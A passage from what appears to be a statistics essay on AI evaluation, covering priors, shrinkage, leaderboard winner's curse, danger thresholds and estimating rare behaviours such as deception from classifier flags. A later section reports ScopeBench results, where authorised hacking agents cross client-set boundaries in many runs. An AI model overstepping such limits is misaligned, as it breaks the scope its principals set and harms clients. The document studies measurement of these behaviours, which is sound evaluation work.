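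A surprising count doesn't show whether the prior or the measurement is wrong. OpenAI faced this question when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on ARC-AGI-3 than its other achievements suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to the test setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The score tripled when the setup kept the reasoning and summarised older context. ARC Prize replied that standard settings make comparisons fair.

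Both sides have valid arguments, because the two setups measure capability under different conditions. Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. A base rate from one setup shouldn't be used for a score from the other.

If the measurement holds up, the evaluator should widen or replace the prior. But an evaluator who does this only after seeing the count uses the same data to choose the prior and to update it, and may be quicker to doubt a prior that gives an unwelcome answer. A mixture avoids this by allowing for a jump in advance. The evaluator might give the March prior 95% of the probability and a flat prior the other 5%. The flat part gives exactly 12 successes a probability of 1/41, far more than the March part does, so after the test it has practically all the weight.

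| Prior, with a perfect detector | 12 of 40 | 120 of 400 | 1,200 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March scores, worth 900 tasks | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.5% |
| March scores, worth 100 tasks | 8.8% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| 95% March (900 tasks), 5% flat | 31.0% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Flat | 31.0% | 30.1% | 30.0% |

The mixture gives the same answers as the flat prior here, but different answers when March is still a good guide. For a model that solves none of the 40 tasks, the mixture gives an estimate of 0.3% and the flat prior gives 2.4%.

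### Does the prior let the analyst choose the answer?

The first column of the table ranges from 1.6% to 31.0% for the same 12 successes. A developer could pick the first prior to make a model look harmless, or the last to impress investors. This is a serious objection when tests are small.

The usual reply is that leaving out the prior is also an assumption, because the maximum-likelihood estimate is the peak of the posterior under a flat prior, and which prior counts as flat depends on how you describe the problem. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Both use Laplace's rule to predict the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Before seeing any data, the first had in effect given a decade without earthquakes a 1/2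 chance, and the second a 1/11 chance.

A flat prior on capability is also not neutral, because its implications depend on whether it is applied to the whole task or to each stage. Suppose a task has two independent stages, and success requires both. A flat prior on the success rate for the whole task has a mean of 50%. A flat prior on the success rate for each stage gives a mean of 25% for the whole task, and about a 60% chance that the whole-task success rate is below 25%.

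This reply doesn't apply to a frequentist who reports 30% with a confidence interval and claims only that the method would capture the true value in most repeated tests, because that claim requires no prior. The hidden assumption enters when someone treats the 30% as the best guess for this particular model. The reply also doesn't imply that all priors are equally good, since the March prior fails a check that anyone can run.

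Stating the prior openly is a better protection than leaving it out. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for language-technology researchers, advises users of Bayesian methods to be clear about their priors and, in most cases, to justify them. It also helps to choose the prior before seeing the count, and to publish the count and the detector's error rates so that readers can substitute their own prior.

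Evaluators can also report how the estimate varies over several reasonable priors. For the 12 passes in 40 with φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10, the four-value prior gave 18.3%, the smooth Beta prior 19.6% and the flat prior 24.7%. Shrinking the corrected score of 23.5% towards a group with a mean of 20% and a spread of 10 points gives 22.0%. Under each of these priors, the chance that the model can solve half of such tasks is at most 1%, so it's fairly safe to conclude that it can't. But the estimates fall on both sides of 20%, so 40 attempts aren't enough for a decision that depends on whether the model can solve a fifth of the tasks.

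## Deciding which estimate to report

The 12 passes in 40 give a raw score of 30%, a corrected score of 23.5% and, with the smooth prior, a posterior expectation of 19.6%. An evaluator should choose which to report based on how readers will use it. A reader who wants the best guess about one model needs a different figure from a reader who will combine the result with other tests.

### The cost of being wrong

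A posterior distribution covers every possible capability, but a report often has room for only one number, a. A loss function measures how bad it is to report a when the true capability is θ. The usual Bayesian rule is to choose the a with the lowest average loss over the posterior.

Suppose the loss is the squared error, (a − θ)², so that an error of ten points is a hundred times as bad as an error of one. Write m for the posterior expectation. Then

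E[(a − θ)²] = (a − m)² + Var(θ),

because the differences between θ and m average to zero. The variance doesn't depend on a, so the loss is lowest at a = m.

If the loss is the absolute error, raising a slightly makes things worse whenever θ is below a and better whenever θ is above it. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

P(θ < a) − P(θ > a),

which is zero at the posterior median.

An all-or-nothing loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one. The average loss from reporting a is 1 − P(θ = a), so the best report is the most probable value, or mode. When θ is continuous, the chance of being exactly right is zero, so textbooks count answers within a small distance of the truth as correct and let that distance shrink to zero. According to *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016), this argument for the mode does not hold in general.

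With the smooth prior, Beta(1.3, 8.7), and the same detector as before, the best reports are:

| Loss | Best report | 3 passes in 40 | 12 passes in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 4.4% | 19.6% |
| Absolute error | Median | 3.6% | 19.2% |
| All or nothing | Mode | 1.5% | 18.4% |

The choice of estimate hardly matters for 12 passes. For 3 passes, the posterior has a long right tail, and its mean is three times its mode.

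The maximum-likelihood estimates are 0% and 23.5%, which differ from all of these. They would match the posterior mode if the prior were flat (see the last section), but other priors generally shift the mode. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) explains that all-or-nothing loss leads to the maximum-likelihood estimate if the posterior is essentially the likelihood. So an evaluator who offers 23.5% as the best guess is acting as if the prior were flat and all errors were equally bad, regardless of size.

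Even then, the prior has to be flat on the right scale. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an overview of Bayesian statistics, notes that the mode generally depends on how we describe the unknown. With a flat prior on θ, the posterior for 12 passes peaks at 23.5%. If we plot the same posterior against the log-odds of success, it peaks at the equivalent of 25.5%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 23.5% on both scales.

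The posterior mean has a similar weakness. The chance that the model solves two independent tasks in a row is the average of θ² over the posterior, which is 4.3%, but squaring the posterior mean gives only 3.8%.

### When the base rate changes the answer

The posterior expectation and the corrected score differ most when the score's standard error is large compared with the differences between comparable models. Suppose the capabilities of those models have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 40 tasks and the running detector, the standard error is 8.3 points, and the base rate has a weight of 41% in the posterior expectation. With the weaker judge from the first section (φ = 0.9 and α = 0.3), the standard error at the same capability is 13 points, and the base rate's weight rises to 63%. With 400 tasks and the running detector, the base rate's weight is only 6%.

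So the posterior expectation is worth computing when there are few tasks or the detector is weak, provided that the base rate is informative. With many tasks and a good, well-measured detector, maximum likelihood is enough. *The Bayesian Way* describes the general theorem: in large samples the two estimates agree, as long as the prior is continuous and positive near the true value. (The earlier list of four capabilities failed this condition.)

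Maximum likelihood is also the better choice when nobody has a credible base rate. The March prior for ARC-AGI-3 turned 12 successes in 40 into an estimate of 1.6%. An evaluator who has only a prior like that should report the corrected score and a wide interval.

The corrected score is also the right estimate to publish when other people will pool the results. Suppose ten evaluators each give the same model 40 different tasks, and each sees 12 passes. If each reports the posterior expectation, the average of their reports is 19.6%. The posterior expectation for the combined data, 120 passes in 400, is 23.0%. The average is lower because it counts the same prior ten times. If the evaluators publish corrected scores instead, anyone pooling them gets 23.5% and can apply the prior once.

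### The highest of ten scores

A score that someone noticed because it was high needs more care. Suppose ten models all have a true capability of 20%, and each takes 40 tasks with the running detector. Each model's corrected score averages 20%, with a standard error of 8.3 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest corrected score averages about

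20% + 1.54 × 8.3 = 33%.

The lowest score averages about 8%. Each of the ten corrections is unbiased, but choosing the highest score selects the model whose score chance raised the most, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

This calculation treats the ten scores as independent. If the models take the same 40 tasks and tend to fail the same ones, their scores are positively correlated, and the highest tends to exceed the others by less. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score averages about 29%.

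The posterior expectation needs no correction for selection if the prior describes the group correctly. In the particle-counter simulation, the seconds with a count of 15 had about 105 emissions on average, whatever made the observer look at them. Similarly, suppose the true capabilities of ten models vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest corrected score then averages 40%, but the true capability of the model that gets it averages 32%. The posterior expectation shrinks each score towards 20%, and for that model it also averages 32%.

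The prior needs to have the right spread, though. If the ten models are identical but the evaluator assumes a spread of 10 points, the winner's 33% shrinks only to 27.7%, which is still almost 8 points too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior under selection. The paper is about online experiments at Meta, where experimenters often use the same data to pick a treatment and to measure its effect. An evaluator can estimate the spread from the ten scores, as in the last section, but ten scores give only a rough estimate.

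Another option is to give the winner 40 new tasks. Its corrected score on the new tasks averages 20% again, because they were not used to choose it.

### Leaderboards and private testing

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on public leaderboards. The researchers resampled the benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new leader's score on the resample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They made each resample smaller than the benchmark because the standard version of the method can fail when models are tied. They then averaged the excess over 5,000 resamples and scaled it to the benchmark's real size. Resampling whole tasks preserves any correlation between models.

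Two of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points, for an adjusted score of 78.3%. Other ways of resampling gave 1.1 to 1.2 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which had 81 models but only 50 tasks.

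These adjustments are much smaller than the 13 points in the example above. Most of the benchmarks have more than 40 tasks, and models on a real leaderboard differ in capability, so only a few are close to first place. The scores are also not corrected for detector errors, and correcting them would magnify the noise.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by picking a leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half, using 200 random splits per benchmark. The adjustment reduced the average size of the bias from 2.38 points to 0.73. Halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large, so the 2.38 figure overstates the problem on full benchmarks. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment reduced the winner's average error from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because no adjustment can remove the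 luck specific to a particular winner's score.

The adjustment also takes the benchmark's grades as given. If the tests pass broken code, 78.3% still includes those false passes.

Correcting for selection isn't always worthwhile. In simulations of randomized experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the largest bias with small samples, noisy data and near-ties. When there was a clear winner, the uncorrected estimate often had lower squared error because the correction added noise. Corrections that were too strong could also make the estimate too low.

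Selection can happen before a score reaches a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The researchers couldn't see these versions' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

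The 17-point gap between the identical copies is due to chance, and it is unsurprising given the margins of error of about 20 points on each score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Some of the 38-point gap between the different versions could be real. Testing several versions is a legitimate way to find the best one, but the score used to choose it is a poor measure of how good it is.

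Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the developer tried. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have a similar problem, because their detectors miss the fainter sources. Vitale, Gerosa and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the properties of a population of compact binaries*, warn that ignoring the missed sources biases conclusions about the population, and that the bias usually grows with the size of the population. Messenger and Veitch, in *Astrophysical event rates in the detection era*, simulated searches that recorded a signal only if it exceeded a threshold. By including the number of times nothing exceeded it, they estimated the event rate without bias, even when 106 of the 126 recorded signals were false alarms.

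### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

Sometimes the figure feeds a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can solve more than 30% of a set of hazardous tasks. With the smooth prior and the running detector, treating its error rates as exact, two tests give these results:

| Test result | Corrected score | Posterior expectation | Probability that θ exceeds 30% |
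|---|---|---|---|
| 12 passes in 40 | 23.5% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 120 passes in 400 | 23.5% | 23.0% | 0.5% |

The longer test gives a higher posterior expectation but a much lower probability of danger. Anyone who compared only the expectations with the threshold would think the second model was riskier.

The decision also depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If P is the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

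P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of needless safeguards).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever P is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Only the first model then needs them. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the cut-off is 9.1% and neither model needs them.

If the developer needs a single estimate of θ instead of a decision, the loss function can also weight underestimates and overestimates differently. For example, if an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best estimate to report is the 90th percentile of the posterior, which is 29% for the 12 passes in 40.

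Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a series of tests for increasingly severe dangers. They place danger on a single scale, call the model's true level y_t, and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Tests for levels above y_t always come back negative, so there are no false positives. If r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

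exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y to y_t.

This is the chance that every test between y and the true level misses. With a constant rate k, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the truth on average. (The paper calls this bias positive, but by its own definition it is negative.)

Suppose the danger threshold is at level 5 and the model has reached level 10. With k = 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If k falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to build harder tests, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Bova and colleagues also find that the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% if the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range. But testing only near the threshold gives evaluators little warning that models are approaching it.

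All these numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that r is hard to infer from real evaluations. They also describe allowing for false positives as a useful extension. False positives could reverse the direction of the bias. If 20 independent tests above the model's true level each had a false-positive rate of α = 0.10, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%, and any false alarm would make the highest detected level too high. But evaluators under deadline pressure may be too quick to dismiss real warnings as false alarms, which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to effective testing.

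### The frequentist case for leaving scores unshrunk

A frequentist can object that shrinkage is unfair to unusual models. If a model has a true capability of 50% in a group that averages 20%, and its score gets a weight of 0.59, its shrunken estimate averages only about 38%. The corrected score averages 50%, and its error doesn't depend on which models the evaluator chose for comparison. A 95% confidence interval also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated tests, whatever that value is. A Bayesian 95% interval does so only on average over models drawn from the prior.

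Bayesians reply that models three standard deviations above their group's mean are rare, and that accepting a large error for them reduces the error for nearly all the others. This argument is strong when the group consists of minor variants of one model, but much weaker when a new generation arrives, as ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Bayesians can also point out that the frequentist coverage guarantee applies to a model chosen before seeing the estimates. When ten models are equally capable, the usual 95% interval for the one with the highest estimate contains its true value only about 78% of the time. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives one frequentist remedy, an interval that stays valid after selection and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

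With enough data the disagreement shrinks, because Bayesian intervals also have nearly the right coverage. *The Bayesian Way* cites a 1966 result by Hartigan that the discrepancy shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the sample size. With 40 tasks, I think the posterior expectation is the better guide for someone who must act on a single model and has a good comparison group. The corrected score is better for publication, because readers can apply their own prior to it.

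### What to report and publish

| Situation | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Best guess for one model, with few tasks or a weak detector | Posterior expectation |
| Many tasks and a good, well-measured detector | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
| No credible base rate | Maximum-likelihood estimate with its interval |
| Results that others will pool | Corrected score, without shrinkage or cutting off at 0 and 1 |
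| Model chosen for its high score | Posterior expectation based on the whole group, or a score on new tasks |
| Decision about a threshold | Probability of exceeding it, with the costs of both errors |

Publishing the following, shown here for the running example, lets readers compute any of these figures themselves:

- **Raw count:** 12 passes in 40 tasks, with one attempt per task, and the number of other models or versions tested.
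- **Error rates:** 95 passes among 100 true successes and 10 among 100 true failures, with a description of how the evaluator chose and labelled these cases.
- **Corrected score:** 23.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 42%.
- **Prior:** Beta(1.3, 8.7), which has a mean of 13%, along with the reason for choosing it and whether the choice came before the count.
- **Posterior:** an expectation of 19.6%, a 95% probability that θ is between 7% and 34%, and an 8% probability that it exceeds 30%, treating the error rates as exact.

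## Estimating rare behaviours from flagged cases

In the running example, the model solved roughly a fifth of the tasks, but many behaviours that evaluators look for, such as deceiving a user, may appear in fewer than one transcript in a thousand. A detector that works well on common behaviours can give a badly wrong rate for rare ones.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, and that a classifier flags 90% of the transcripts that contain it (φ = 0.9) and 1% of those that don't (α = 1%). It then flags 90 real cases and 999 harmless transcripts, for a total of 1,089. The raw flag rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 8% of the flagged transcripts contain the behaviour.

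Nearly all of this error comes from α. A classifier that caught all 100 real cases would flag 1,099 transcripts, which is just as misleading. Reducing α to 0.1% instead would cut the total to 190.

Tests on balanced data understate the share of flags that will be false when a behaviour is rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to detect hidden intentions in the output of other models. In one category, 82% of GPT-4.1's flags were correct when half of the cases contained the behaviour. With the same error rates, only about 19% would be correct if 5% of cases contained it.

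### Why the usual correction is fragile

The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% if the evaluator knows φ and α exactly. As in the Santa Clara antibody survey, small errors in α spoil it:

| Values the evaluator believes | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| φ = 0.9, α = 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| φ = 0.9, α = 0.9% | 0.21% |
| φ = 0.9, α = 1.1% | −0.01%, cut off at 0 |
| φ = 0.8, α = 1.0% | 0.11% |

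An error of 0.1 percentage points in α amounts to about 100 transcripts, as many as there are real cases, so it either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero.

Measuring α well enough is usually impractical. With 1,000 labelled harmless transcripts, its standard error is 0.31 percentage points, three times the rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about a million labels, ten times as many transcripts as the evaluator has.

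### Labelling flagged and unflagged cases

A better approach is to label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts and scale the results up, as with the heart scan. Suppose the evaluator labels 300 of the 1,089 flagged transcripts and finds 25 real cases, and labels 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged ones and finds none. The estimated number of real cases is

1,089 × 25/300 + 98,911 × 0/1,000 = 91 + 0 = 91,

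or 0.09% of all transcripts. The flagged part has a standard error of about 15 cases.

This calculation uses the precision, which is the share of flags that are real, instead of α. A 10% error in the precision changes the flagged part of the estimate by only 10%, whereas the same error in α doubled the corrected rate.

The unflagged group is the weak point of the estimate. In this example it contains ten real cases, so a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. But a sample with none is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or almost 300 missed cases. If the sample included one real case, that case would count as 99 and roughly double the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier missed no more than 50 real cases, the evaluator would need to label about 5,900 unflagged transcripts and find no real cases.

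An evaluator who knows the sensitivity φ from elsewhere can avoid some of this work by dividing the 91 real flagged cases by φ. If φ is 0.9, the estimate is 101. The estimate's accuracy depends on the value used for φ, but an error in φ has a limited effect. If φ were really 0.8, the estimate would be 113.

The scaling works for any sampling scheme with known probabilities. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) describes the general rule, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each case by one over its chance of selection. In the example above, each flagged transcript has a weight of 3.6 and each unflagged one a weight of 99. Evaluators can therefore sample more heavily where the behaviour is more likely, for instance among unflagged transcripts that scored just below the cut-off. In Leipus's simulations, such targeting often made estimates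 much less variable, but it could bias them when the classifier's error rates or cut-off didn't suit the true prevalence.

Leipus also allows for mistakes by the human moderators, which matter a great deal for rare events. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless transcripts as real cases, a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts will contain about five such mistakes. Scaled up to all unflagged transcripts, these mistakes add almost 500 false cases to the estimate, five times the true total. Reviewing every apparent miss a second time takes little work, because there are so few.

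### What published estimates measured

Many studies check only the flagged cases. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied detectors of psychological risk factors to real conversations with chatbots. A two-stage detector, in which a language model must confirm each flag, had an estimated precision of 76.3%, compared with 38.1% for a simple linear classifier. The paper acknowledges that it could not estimate how many cases either detector missed or how common the risk factors were, because it had no labels on a representative sample of responses.

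Readers can correct a raw rate themselves if a study reports both precision and sensitivity. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classified conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For conversations in which people were mainly expressing themselves, the classifier had a precision of 0.35 and a sensitivity of 0.78. Multiplying the flagged share by 0.35/0.78 gives the corrected share, a little under half the raw one. The study treats its raw figure as a noisy upper bound, which seems right. The correction would be rough, since the accuracy figures come from only about 50 labelled conversations per country.

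One precision figure may not suit every category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a list of security risks with a large collection of AI incidents, which a classifier sorted by type. Reviewers checked 323 of its classifications and found that precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. Two categories with 100 flags each could therefore contain 13 and 93 real incidents. For one group of incidents with no measured precision, the study used a flat prior with a mean of 50%. That mean would be almost four times too high if the classifier did as badly there as in its worst category.

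*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined both flagged and unflagged messages. After weighting, only about 42% of the messages flagged by its word lists were real mistreatment of the AI. Of 29 messages that neither of its detectors had flagged, 4 were mistreatment under a broader definition (14%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). Unflagged messages greatly outnumber flagged ones in most chat data, so even at a rate of 5.5%, the detectors could miss more cases than they catch.

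Random checks can also put a limit on what a whole monitoring system misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. An AI judge looked for conversations about risk that the safety classifier had missed, and psychologists reviewed the new flags from one of the two batches. That search can't find cases that both the judge and the classifier missed, so clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations chosen without regard to either system. The study reports an upper bound of 3/n on the share of conversations with missed risk, which is 0.5% for 600. This bound should be compared with how common the risk is. A system that found risk in 1% of conversations and missed it in another 0.5% would catch only two-thirds of the cases.

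### ScopeBench's over-flagging judge

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that do authorised hacking stay within the limits a client sets. Each of the 30 tasks hides a secret code behind a boundary the agent is told not to cross, so an agent that submits the code must have broken the rules. Agents can also break the rules without submitting the code, so an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the record of every run where the agent didn't submit it.

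Eight models made 1,440 runs under stated limits. In 227 of these they submitted the code, and the judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213. An expert then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the flagged runs, 36 were real violations, and the expert found none among the unflagged ones. Scaling up gives

331 × 36/50 + 882 × 0/50 = 238

real violations among the runs without a submitted code, so about 93 of the judge's flags were false alarms. The overall violation rate falls from 39% to 32%.

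The 93 false alarms come from about 975 innocent runs, so α is about 9.5%. Caldwell and colleagues used this rate to adjust each model's figure. They treat the unadjusted rates as their main result and the adjusted ones as a check. In terms of violations, four of the eight models did as follows:

| Model | Submitted the code | Adding the judge's flags | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
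| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.0% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% |

The adjustment removes all 16 of the judge's flags for Trinity. The judge flagged 9.3% of that model's runs without a submitted code, slightly less than the 9.5% it would flag if none of them contained a violation. Some of the 16 may still be real violations, and the interval for the adjusted violation rate is 0.6% to 13.3%.

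An earlier test of the same judge shows why the audit had to use runs from the main experiment. On 100 runs labelled by five people, 89% of the judge's flags were correct, compared with 72% in the audit, but α was 35%. The precision was high only because 74 of the 100 runs were violations. Correcting the main results with that α would remove every violation the judge found, because the judge flagged only 27% of the runs without a submitted code, which is below the 35% false-positive rate.

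The audit's estimate of 100% for the judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 5.8%, or about 51 missed violations among the 882. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 82%.

### Using scores instead of a cut-off

Most classifiers produce a score, and the evaluator flags everything above a cut-off. This discards information, because a transcript far above the cut-off is more likely to be a real case of the behaviour than one just above it. Gravitational-wave astronomers have the same problem. Their searches score each candidate event on how well it matches a predicted signal, and noise also produces many candidates.

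Farr, Gair and colleagues (2013), in *Counting And Confusion*, estimate the numbers of real and false events together from all the scores. Let R and B be the expected numbers of real events and false ones. Let f(x) be the distribution of scores for real events and b(x) the distribution for false ones. The expected number of events near a score x is then proportional to R f(x) + B b(x), and the posterior is

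p(R, B | scores) ∝ p(R, B) × e^(−R−B) × ∏ [R f(xᵢ) + B b(xᵢ)],

where the product runs over all the events. The exponential penalises values of R and B that predict many more events than the search found. Each bracket allows for both possible origins of an event, so nobody has to decide which events are real. For given R and B, the probability that event i is real is

R f(xᵢ) / [R f(xᵢ) + B b(xᵢ)].

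Farr and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 13 real events and 85 false ones. The method couldn't confidently classify most individual events as real or false, but the true rates lay well within its posterior distributions.

They compared this with counting everything above a cut-off as real. In the table, the last column scales each count up for the real events expected below the cut-off:

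| Cut-off score | Events above it | Of these, real | Estimated total of real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.82 | 30 | 11 | 39 |
| 4.07 | 18 | 11 | 28 |
| 4.38 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The highest cut-off works well, but the researchers could choose it only because they knew which simulated events were real. The middle cut-off, 4.07, is a score that a real event and a false one are about equally likely to get. Because false events were nine times as common, an event with exactly that score had only about a 10% chance of being real.

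Relying on the single highest score is even worse. In another of their examples, a search finds on average one real event above a certain level. There is a 1-in-64 chance that the top event will score more than four times that level. If it does, an estimate based on that event alone can be about 64 times too high. The full method avoids this because it also uses the absence of other high scores as evidence.

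The same idea works for the 100,000 transcripts. Suppose the classifier's scores fall into three bands, and the old cut-off lies between the low and middle bands:

| Score | Share of real cases | Share of harmless cases | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.95% | 30 | 949 | 979 |
| Low | 10% | 99% | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

If the evaluator knows the two columns of shares exactly, the cut-off method estimates the 100 real cases with a standard error of about 37. Using all three bands reduces it to about 17, because the high band contains most of the real cases and few false alarms. The estimate is also less sensitive to errors in those shares. If the evaluator assumes that 0.045% of harmless cases score high when the true share is 0.05%, the high band alone gives about 108 real cases instead of 100.

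The shares are hard to learn because only about five of 10,000 labelled harmless transcripts would score high. Physicists learn f(x) by adding artificial signals to the data. To learn b(x), they shift the recordings from different detectors relative to one another, so that matches between them can't come from a real wave. Farr and colleagues include both kinds of events in the likelihood, but use them only to help determine the shapes of f and b, not R or B. This assumes that artificial signals score like real ones, which they regard as less certain than the corresponding assumption about the shifted recordings. An AI evaluator who writes examples of a rare behaviour to test a classifier also has to assume that those examples score like real ones.

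### When the detector finds nothing

A search for a rare behaviour often ends with no detections. If 300 transcripts produce none, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate is 0. Laplace's rule, which assumes a flat prior, gives 1/302, or 0.33%.

An upper bound is usually more useful than either figure. If the true rate is θ and the detector never misses, the chance of finding nothing in 300 independent transcripts is (1 − θ)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when θ is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after no detections in n transcripts is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At a rate of 1%, a million conversations would contain about 10,000 instances of the behaviour, so finding none in 300 transcripts is weak evidence about a system with millions of users.

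If the detector catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 2%. The bound should also allow for uncertainty in φ when φ is known only roughly. If a detector caught 5 of 10 known cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 0.2, which would raise the bound to about 5%.

The choice of prior matters more here than usual, since the data contain so little. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, compares several priors for a radiation counter that registers nothing. The prior proportional to 1/s, which the particle-counter section tried on a source of unknown strength, fails completely because the posterior can't add up to one. Three others work. Applied to 300 transcripts, they give:

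| Prior on the rate | Posterior expectation | 95% upper bound | Bound if the detector catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.33% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Proportional to 1/√rate | 0.17% | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.17% | 0.50% | 1.0% |

Semkow prefers the maximum-entropy prior, which falls exponentially as the rate rises, because it had the lowest bias and risk of the three. But he calculated both with the true rate set to zero, its maximum-likelihood estimate, and a prior that favours low rates will do well in that comparison. The maximum-entropy prior also has the same effect as an earlier search of the same size that found nothing, so its bound of 0.5% is what the rule of three gives for 600 transcripts. An evaluator who has looked at only 300 transcripts needs some other reason to believe the behaviour is rare.

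Semkow also argues that classical statistics has no acceptable answer for zero counts, since the maximum-likelihood estimate and its estimated variance are both zero. This seems too strong, because the 1% bound above needs no prior, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes such bounds as classical. For a safety claim, the 1% bound is the better one to report unless separate evidence supports a lower rate.

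### Estimating rare successes

Evaluators face the same shortage of positive cases when a model almost never completes a task. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a few hundred attempts will probably all fail. Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate such low success rates in 2024. One, the milestone method, divides a task into steps and starts the model on each step from a prepared position. Multiplying the success rates for the steps gives an estimate for the whole task. A model that passes each of four steps 10% of the time would have an estimated success rate of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and a few dozen runs per step would be enough to see some successes.

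In the other method, expert best-of-N, a human expert guides the model, and the evaluator scales the result down to account for the expert's help.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found that both methods give less variable estimates than repeating the whole task, but that they are biased. The milestone method underestimated the true solve rate on many real-world tasks, which they attribute to its restrictive assumptions. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and more severely, because of a flaw in how it scales the results.

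Multiplying the success rates of the steps can underestimate how often a model completes the task. Suppose a model understands the task and passes all four steps in one run out of ten, and fails every step in the other nine. Its true success rate is 10%. Each step tested separately also has a success rate of 10%, so the milestone method gives one in 10,000, which is a thousand times too low. The method can also miss a route that skips one of the steps. If the model always fails the third step but can sometimes solve the task without it, the estimate will be zero.

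Scaling an estimate down to account for expert help can have a similar effect. Suppose the expert chooses one of ten suggestions at each of three points, and the evaluator counts each choice as a one-in-ten chance, which shrinks the estimate by a factor of 1,000. If half of the suggestions at each point would have worked, the model's chance of getting past all three points without the expert was one in eight.

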